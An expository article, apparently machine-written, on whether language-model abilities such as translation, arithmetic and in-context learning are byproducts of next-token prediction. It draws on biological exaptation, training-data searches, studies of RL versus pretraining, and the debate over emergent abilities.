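# Capabilities that arise as byproducts of next-token prediction in language models

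## What it means to call a capability a byproduct

A large language model is a neural network that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it to predict well on an enormous body of writing. The resulting models can also translate, answer questions, do arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020. Researchers sometimes call such abilities byproducts of next-token prediction, and a few compare them to biological traits that now serve a purpose they did not evolve for. The word "byproduct" can mean several things here, and an ability may be a byproduct in one sense but not in another.

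### Next-token prediction and its loss

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls the core idea "astonishingly simple". The model works through a text from left to right. At each position it has the preceding tokens and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the token that actually follows serves as the answer. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. If a model met those three cases in a row, its average loss would be 1.80. In general, for a text of n tokens s₁ to sₙ,

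loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions and each term is the log probability of a token given everything before it. The training procedure, gradient descent, works out how a slight change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would alter the loss on a batch of text. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

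This stage is called pretraining. Post-training is any training that follows, usually with far less data. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes two common forms. In instruction tuning, people write instructions with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces alternative answers, and a second network that has learned human preferences picks the best. A chat assistant's ability to follow instructions therefore reveals little about pretraining, because developers train for that ability in post-training. Claims about byproducts are easiest to judge for base models, which have had only pretraining.

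### Adaptation, exaptation and spandrel

The comparison with biology rests on a distinction that Gould and Vrba (1982) drew in *Exaptation*. They observed that biologists applied the word "adaptation" by two different criteria, how a feature arose and what it is good for now. They kept the word for features that natural selection built for their present role, and coined "exaptation" for features that are useful now but originated in some other way. Feathers are the standard example. Gould and Vrba illustrated the terms with a scenario, which they did not assert was correct, in which feathers first evolved as insulation, large feathers on the arms then helped a running animal catch insects, and flight came later. In this scenario, feathers are an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for flight. Once flight mattered to survival, selection reshaped feathers for it, and Gould and Vrba called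 these refinements secondary adaptations.

An exaptation need not have had an earlier function. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, had already drawn attention to features that exist only because of how something else takes shape. Mounting a dome on rounded arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaicists decorated these spaces with designs that fit so well that the spaces seem made for them. Gould gave a biological example in a 1997 exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker in The New York Review of Books. A snail that grows by winding a tube around an axis leaves a hollow along that axis. A very few species brood their young there, but thousands do not. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould held that such features count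 as byproducts whatever use they later acquire. A spandrel can therefore become an exaptation, as the hollow did in the brooding snails. Feathers were never spandrels, since on the usual account they had a function from the start.

A trait's present usefulness is poor evidence of why it arose. Gould and Vrba cite Darwin's example of the open sutures in a newborn mammal's skull. These sutures ease birth, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too. Similarly, a language model's skill at a task does not show whether training rewarded that skill.

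### Three senses of "byproduct"

An ability can be *unnamed* (not stated in the training objective), *undemonstrated* (with no examples in the training data), or *unforeseen* by the people who built the model.

The loss formula mentions only tokens and probabilities, so it names no ability of a base model other than prediction, not even grammar. Being unnamed is therefore a weak test of whether an ability is a byproduct, and it doesn't show that training did not favor the ability. Radford, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with translation in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. Suppose a training text contains the words "translate to french", then an English sentence, then its French version. A model must translate the sentence to predict the French tokens correctly. A conventional translation system would train on those tokens alone,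 whereas next-token prediction scores them by the same rule along with all the others. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translations. The paper describes this as a somewhat toy setting, where the difficulty is whether training gets close to that minimum in practice. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than under explicit supervision.

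GPT-2's training data also contained demonstrations of translation. The training set, WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, and Radford and colleagues printed passages from it in which English and French appear together. In one, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. In another, a news item quotes a politician in French and gives the English translation. Whether the training data demonstrates an ability also depends on how narrowly the ability is defined. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a large body of text may demonstrate addition many times without including 417 + 286.

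An ability that surprises some people may have been expected by others. Radford and colleagues had speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to learn the tasks demonstrated in its text, in order to predict the text better, and they designed their tests to find out. Nolfi's statement that nobody anticipated that guessing the next word could induce such a range of abilities is therefore wrong if taken literally. Particular abilities still surprised developers. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. Amodei said that OpenAI had not anticipated GPT-3's ability to speak Italian or write Python, and that the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript.

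GPT-2's training objective did not name French translation, but the training data contained examples of it and the developers tested for it. GPT-3's objective did not name Python either, and according to Amodei, the ability to write it was unforeseen, although the web contains a lot of Python code. An ability can also be easy to foresee even when the training data doesn't demonstrate it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave models repeated strings of random tokens and identified components that raise the probability of the correct continuation. Hardly anyone writes such strings, but a researcher who knows that a model contains a general rule for continuing repetitions can predict that it will continue these.

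### In-context learning as a test case

In-context learning means getting better at a prediction or task by using the text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use the term in two senses. The first is that loss falls at later tokens. By the 500th token of a document, the language, subject and names have usually become clear, so the next token is easier to predict than it was at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference between the losses at those two positions, averaged over many documents. The second sense is few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few solved examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French equivalents, and the model answers a new case.

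The fall in loss as a model reads more of a document looks like an adaptation, because training rewards the use of context in every document long enough to have one. Olsson and colleagues remark that this is in some sense "just what a sequence model is designed to do". Few-shot prompting looks more like an exaptation, because people repurposed a capacity for exploiting earlier text as a way to specify their own tasks.

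Experiments support treating few-shot accuracy and the drop in loss between early and late tokens as separate measures. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling heads that encode which task the examples illustrate greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, disabling heads that copy earlier patterns reduced it little more than disabling random heads, as long as heads that did both jobs were left active. The copying heads mattered more than the task heads for the drop in loss, except in the smaller models, though the difference shrank with scale. A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

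Training could still have rewarded few-shot learning, even though it relies on separate machinery. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats any sequence in which context substantially lowers the loss on later predictions as eliciting a kind of in-context learning, and few-shot learning is one part of that range. Vocabulary lists and pages of worked exercises closely resemble few-shot prompts, so when pretraining text contains them, the loss rewards something very close to the ability that users later rely on. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many of the task-encoding heads had been copying heads earlier in training, so their role changed while the objective stayed the same and before any user had written a prompt. The term "exaptation" therefore describes how people use few-shot learning better than it describes the mechanism.

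Three-digit addition raises a different problem, because training rewards it only where the text contains sums. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million is the answer to a written sum, and that learning to add raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on each such token falls by 6.8, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000068. However small the reward, addition learned from those sums is still an adaptation by Gould and Vrba's criterion, because a user who asks for a sum is using it for what training rewarded. It would be an exaptation if training had built the mechanism for another task, such as predicting dates and prices in text that contained no sums.

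### Indirect acquisition and changing functions

Nolfi explains how prediction could produce such skills. Predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the preceding text, and that understanding draws on cognitive skills, so training a model to predict also indirectly pushes it to acquire those skills. To predict what a character in a story will say, for instance, it helps to work out what the character wants and to separate what has happened from what the character knows has happened. A skill is less likely to emerge the more indirectly it is linked to prediction. Nolfi therefore proposes that language is unusually favourable because the prediction error is very informative about the system's skills, written text lacks the sensitivity to tiny disturbances that makes physical systems hard to predict, and there is a huge amount of text.

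The argument shows only that a skill would lower the loss. A model might instead acquire a simpler shortcut that predicts nearly as well. Nolfi also says that improvements in a system's skills always reduce the error. That may be true of the total, but the figures for addition suggest that it reveals little about any one skill. Nolfi further conjectures that a model's abilities are probably limited to those of the humans who wrote the text, even if it might outperform any individual human. He contrasts this with systems that learn by trial and error, which can find strategies unknown to people. The conjecture therefore applies at most to pretraining, and we can infer little from it about a model that has since gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

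Nolfi describes indirectly acquired skills as side effects and compares them to walking and flying, which evolved because they helped organisms reproduce. But biologists regard walking as an adaptation, because selection favoured it for what it did. If comprehension lowers the loss and training strengthens it for that reason, then comprehension is also an adaptation, and it is a byproduct only in the sense that the training objective doesn't specify it.

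Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related argument against calling an AI "just a next-token predictor". The training objective explains how a mechanism came to exist, but not how it works. Evolution, for example, shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer sold it as one and altered it for play, with colours and moulds. WD-40 is made to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has left the basic formula largely unchanged, so on this view it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate. They argue that language models resemble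 Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the new use is the co-option and the redesign is a secondary adaptation.

By this test, a base model is like WD-40, because people can prompt it to translate but no one has yet reshaped it for that purpose. The test has to be applied to each ability separately, since training a model to be agreeable may not affect its arithmetic. How deep the reshaping goes is disputed. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment techniques mainly control a model's output and leave its core semantic capabilities largely unchanged. If so, many of a chat assistant's abilities still come from pretraining, even if their function has since changed.

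### Where the analogy stops

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single model. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, notes that the best known way to gain capabilities from a given amount of compute is to train one big model rather than divide the compute among millions of tiny variants. Some writers, however, see a closer likeness. van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training is more like hyper-accelerated evolution than learning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that in a simple reinforcement learner, the weight on a response grows with its success, much as a successful type spreads through a population. This resemblance applies to a system that tries out responses and keeps the successful ones, which is closer to some post-training than to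 pretraining, where the text supplies the right token every time. Models can also inherit behaviour from earlier models in a loose sense. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies keeping a model's successful outputs and mixing them into the training data of later models, which could pass on behaviour that nobody chose to transmit.

The other difference is that users and developers do the co-opting in language models. In biology, Pinker argued, natural selection does it. He asked Gould "Co-opted by what?" in The New York Review of Books and gave that answer. Gould agreed that selection later modified the feature but denied that this changed its origin. Technology is a closer parallel to language models. *Accelerated innovation through repurposing* gives the example of audio compact discs, which people turned into storage for computer data. A few-shot prompt benefits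 the person who writes it without changing the model's weights, and nothing in that exchange corresponds to a gain in fitness.

Perhaps for these reasons, the biologists' term "exaptation" has not become the usual one, even in papers close to the idea. Neither Nolfi nor Grzankowski and colleagues use it, though both argue from evolution at length, and Olsson and colleagues write that a copying mechanism could be "re-purposed". *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) does use the term, in an appendix, for attention heads that were shaped by copying text and that the experimenter reused, with their weights frozen, in a task without language. *Position: There are futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see*, a 2026 conference paper, applies it to research ideas rather than to model capabilities.

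Calling a capability a byproduct is a causal claim and needs evidence. *Consciousness at sea*, an article on the evolution of consciousness, cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that a byproduct explanation must reconstruct the developmental link between the byproduct and the trait that selection favoured. The failure of an adaptive explanation is not enough to establish it. For a language model, that means finding out what the training text rewarded and how the ability grew out of it. Gould and Vrba conceded that the history of a biological feature is hard to recover and sometimes lost. Developers of language models have an easier task because they can keep the training text, save copies of the model during training, and train it again with something left out.

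## What tests of finished models and searches of their training data show

Pretraining a large model again with some of its training text left out is expensive, so most evidence about byproducts comes from models that already exist. Researchers test a finished model on a task, then search its training text for examples of that task, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### GPT-3's arithmetic and word puzzles

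In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and tested them without changing any weights. In zero-shot tests, the prompt contained only an instruction. One-shot tests added one solved example, and few-shot tests typically added 10 to 100.

GPT-3 was tested on 2,000 random problems of each arithmetic type, and only exact answers counted as correct. With examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 25–26% on four-digit addition and subtraction. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of every other type. How abrupt this difference looks depends partly on the scoring rule. These results are from 2020 and don't show the limits of later models.

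Brown and colleagues also devised five word puzzles and tested GPT-3 on them using 10,000 common words. In one, the model had to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved about 67% of these in the few-shot test, 45% with one example and 8% with none. When the letters of a word were rotated, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", it solved roughly 38%, 22% and 4%. It almost never restored a reversed word. The puzzles are harder for a language model than they look, because it reads tokens that often cover most of a word and has to work out the letters inside them.

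Brown and colleagues took the low zero-shot scores as a sign that GPT-3 was learning the puzzles from the prompt, since such artificial tasks seldom appear in ordinary text, but they said they could not be certain. A bare instruction may instead have left it unclear which puzzle the user wanted, and the examples may have clarified this. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a task or helps it recognise one from training. They described a range of cases, with word puzzles and made-up words probably near the "learning" end, while translation must have come from pretraining.

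Earlier work had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. GPT-3's developers reasoned that in-context learning might improve in a similar way, because it draws on many skills stored in the weights, and they built the model to test that hypothesis. The overall result was therefore not a surprise to them, though nobody had predicted the score on any particular task.

### Searching the data for sums

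To find out whether GPT-3 was reciting sums from memory, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of these, and 2 of their subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which one would not particularly expect from a model that was looking up stored answers.

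The search is good evidence against recitation, but much weaker evidence that the data lacked demonstrations of addition. It found 17 of 2,000 random problems, so the whole training set probably contains several thousand different three-digit additions in the two formats searched, plus others in formats the search could not match, such as columns of figures. Several thousand worked sums are too few to supply 80% of the answers, but they could help a model learn a method.

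Text overlap can also make it look as if a model saw test questions in training when it didn't. Brown and colleagues checked their benchmarks for long word sequences that also occurred in the training data, and this flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading-comprehension tests. In a sample they examined by hand, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The matches for the word puzzles were mostly trivial, such as "kayak = kayak".

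Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that a search for exact phrases is too narrow. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data, so they used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on a public 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and asked the models to multiply and add small numbers, the first below 100 and the second no higher than 50. They compared accuracy on problems whose first number was in the most common tenth with accuracy on problems whose first number was in the rarest tenth.

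With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher with common numbers than with rare ones. Where it scored 88%, the gap was 17 points. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J reached 99.6% on that task with eight examples.

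This correlation has several possible explanations, and Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in writing and also easy to multiply. A model might also represent a number better after seeing it often, in which case it would still be calculating, but less reliably with unfamiliar numbers. The result does rule out a skill that works equally well on all numbers, and a single average score would not have shown this.

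In one variation, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. With 16 examples, its accuracy on addition was 26%, compared with 89% when the prompt named the operation. GPT-J could add, but it was poor at inferring from examples that it should add. This bears on the question that Brown and colleagues left open, and it fits the view that prompts mostly call up tasks a model already knows, at least for a model of GPT-J's size.

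The training task also affects performance outside arithmetic. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024) that GPT-4 reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the correct answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one.

### Translation pairs in PaLM's data

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM could translate, although Google did not deliberately include translations in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for an explanation by searching the 780 billion tokens of that data for translations between English and 44 other languages. They first used a program that labels the language of each token to find passages containing a run of English and a run of another language, which made up 1.4% of the data. They then split these passages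 into sentences and used a second model to turn each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. They counted sentences whose vectors were close enough as translation pairs.

They found more than 30 million pairs, in 0.34% of the passages. To check that these were real translations, they trained a separate French-to-English system on the pairs. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was within one point of the score of a system trained on the same amount of standard translation data. PaLM's training data also contained the usual prompt format, which puts the language's name and a colon before each sentence. The data therefore included many examples of translation, although PaLM's training objective was not specific to translation.

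To test whether PaLM needed the translation pairs in its training data to translate, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They replaced the passages that contained translation pairs with other bilingual text. In a further version, they removed all the bilingual text they had detected. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

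| Model size | Examples in prompt | Full data | Without translation pairs | Without any bilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 8 billion | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its zero-shot score when about 0.5% of its training examples changed, but the larger one lost far less. Briakou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English alone, as nearly as their tools allowed. It still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt, but only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it relied on shared spellings and small amounts of foreign text that the filters had missed.

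The small model therefore learned much of its translation ability from the demonstrations, while the bigger model could learn most of its ability from less direct evidence. Any claim that this trend continues up to 540 billion parameters is a guess, because nobody retrained PaLM itself. The 8-billion-parameter models were trained on no more text than the small ones and were probably undertrained, which makes the comparison between sizes less reliable.

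### Pretraining or post-training?

GPT-3, GPT-J and PaLM were base models, so whatever they could do came from pretraining. Current assistants have also had post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning (which includes instruction tuning) followed by a good deal of reinforcement learning. If such a system solves a hard mathematics problem, its score alone is not enough to determine which stage produced the ability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their earlier tests on OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They found that o1 did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. This shows that pretraining influenced o1's errors, but it does not establish where o1's successes came from.

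*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two ways that post-training could raise a model's score. It might elicit an ability, by making the model do reliably what the base model already did occasionally, or create one that the base model could not reach. The obvious way to tell these apart is to give the base model many more attempts.

Most such studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Researchers then compare the models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

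pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Its average score is 1% with one attempt and about 92% with 256. If reinforcement learning makes it solve the first problem every time and the second one never, the trained model scores 50% however many attempts it gets. That is far above the base model's score with one attempt but far below its score with 256.

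Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which covers mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also showed that a base model gave high probability to solutions its trained counterpart had written. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did improve scores at every number of attempts.

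Reinforcement learning can change a model's preferred token at surprisingly few positions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. But each substituted token affects everything after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long, so the substitutions may have changed the solutions much more than the 4% figure suggests.

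### Replies to the crossover result

The first dispute is about what pass@k counts, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that trained models then do better than base models at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. On a much harder competition set, 5 of 6 did, but six problems are too few to show how much lucky guesses matter on hard problems, where they are most likely. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in their programming results, since code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

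Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved during pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. When they fine-tuned the model first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had mostly gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to see a crossover. The same may be true of the sixteen attempts in *KARL* (2026), which reports that a trained search agent's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen.

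A more convincing reconciliation comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They checked every step of a solution as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length improved pass@1 on those problems but did not change pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. Popular mathematics benchmarks may resemble the 2-to-10-operation problems, because pretraining data already covers the benchmarks' material well.

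The base model has to succeed occasionally because a common training method scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them equal the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, partly because of the teacher's solutions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5 points.

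Researchers disagree about whether knowing the separate steps of a task is enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models learned individual functions and reinforcement learning then taught them to combine two. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended chains of algebra problems only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some that could carry out every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. Qu therefore recommends measuring how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step alone before reinforcement learning begins.

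Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would let them overtake their base models, so these findings don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. Their result supports crediting pretraining with many of the solutions those models found. However, a correct solution that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct.

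Even a base model may be a poor guide to what ordinary text teaches. Developers increasingly add a stage called mid-training, which keeps next-token prediction but switches to selected material, often laid out as instructions and answers. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model on data that was 20% high-quality mathematics. Adding another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the benefit of reinforcement learning on harder problems far more than making the model four times larger. An ability learned from text chosen to teach it is a byproduct only in the weak sense that the training objective does not name it.

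## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% between its two largest sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of similar cases and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some scale, then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Later work disputes both that these abilities appear suddenly and that they are unpredictable.

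### The reported thresholds

One example is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

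Wei and colleagues acknowledged that these thresholds are not fixed properties of the abilities. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data may explain some of the difference. The thresholds are also imprecise, because developers trained each model in only a few sizes. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters and no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion, so the results cannot show whether accuracy jumped or rose steadily between those sizes.

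Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring rules had created the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even at sizes where accuracy stayed near chance. The small models were therefore improving in a way that accuracy did not measure, although the loss did not predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. On three tasks, Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

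### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the doubt about scoring into a quantitative argument. They began with the smooth fall in loss and supposed, for illustration, that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (c/N)ᵃ

where c and a are positive constants. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the right token, so p also rises smoothly as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that only an exact match counts as correct. The model has to get all L tokens right. If its errors are independent of one another,

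accuracy ≈ pᴸ

By contrast, the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

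Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token on average but adds only 3 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes one and a half wrong tokens and adds about 30 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the ability was missing from the first two models and had appeared in the third.

A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model with an accuracy of 0.24% has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 2,000 questions, it would get about five right on average, and its chance of scoring zero would be below 1%.

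Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single token, because the usual rule gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and no marks otherwise. On a question with two options, if the probability a model gives the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

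Real errors are not independent. Failing to carry a 1, for example, makes a mistake in one column depend on the digits in another. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo conceded this and claimed only that the approximation resembles the published curves.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer), performance improved gradually with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above zero. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

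They then looked at the BIG-Bench cases that Wei had labelled emergent by hand. More than 92% of these were scored by exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics overall. For a more direct check, they took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

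For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single characters, but suddenly when scored on classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

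The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also allowed that some jumps might reflect a real break in the underlying trend, and that human judgments of quality might have thresholds.

### Objections to the argument

Partial credit may not measure what people want from a model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, which is a small error by edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. Exact match is the appropriate measure for someone who needs the correct total, and a rise in accuracy from 10% to nearly 100% is a large change even if the token probabilities changed smoothly.

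The formula supports this objection for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and each must be right, a success rate of 95% per step gives a 0.6% chance of finishing correctly. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore take a model from almost always failing at such a task to usually succeeding. This jump comes from the task's requirements, but in practice it matters as much as one caused by an abrupt change inside the model.

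Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results they obtained with more test data. The graph shows accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as going from 1% to 10%. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jumps "evaporate", but the graph does support the narrower finding that the small models' accuracy was above zero.

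They also object that some jumps still appear under metrics that give partial credit, as Wei and colleagues had found. However, two of the metrics Wei and colleagues used, BLEU and ROUGE, reward longer matching sequences. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both can change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Those results are therefore weaker evidence of an abrupt change in the model than they first seem.

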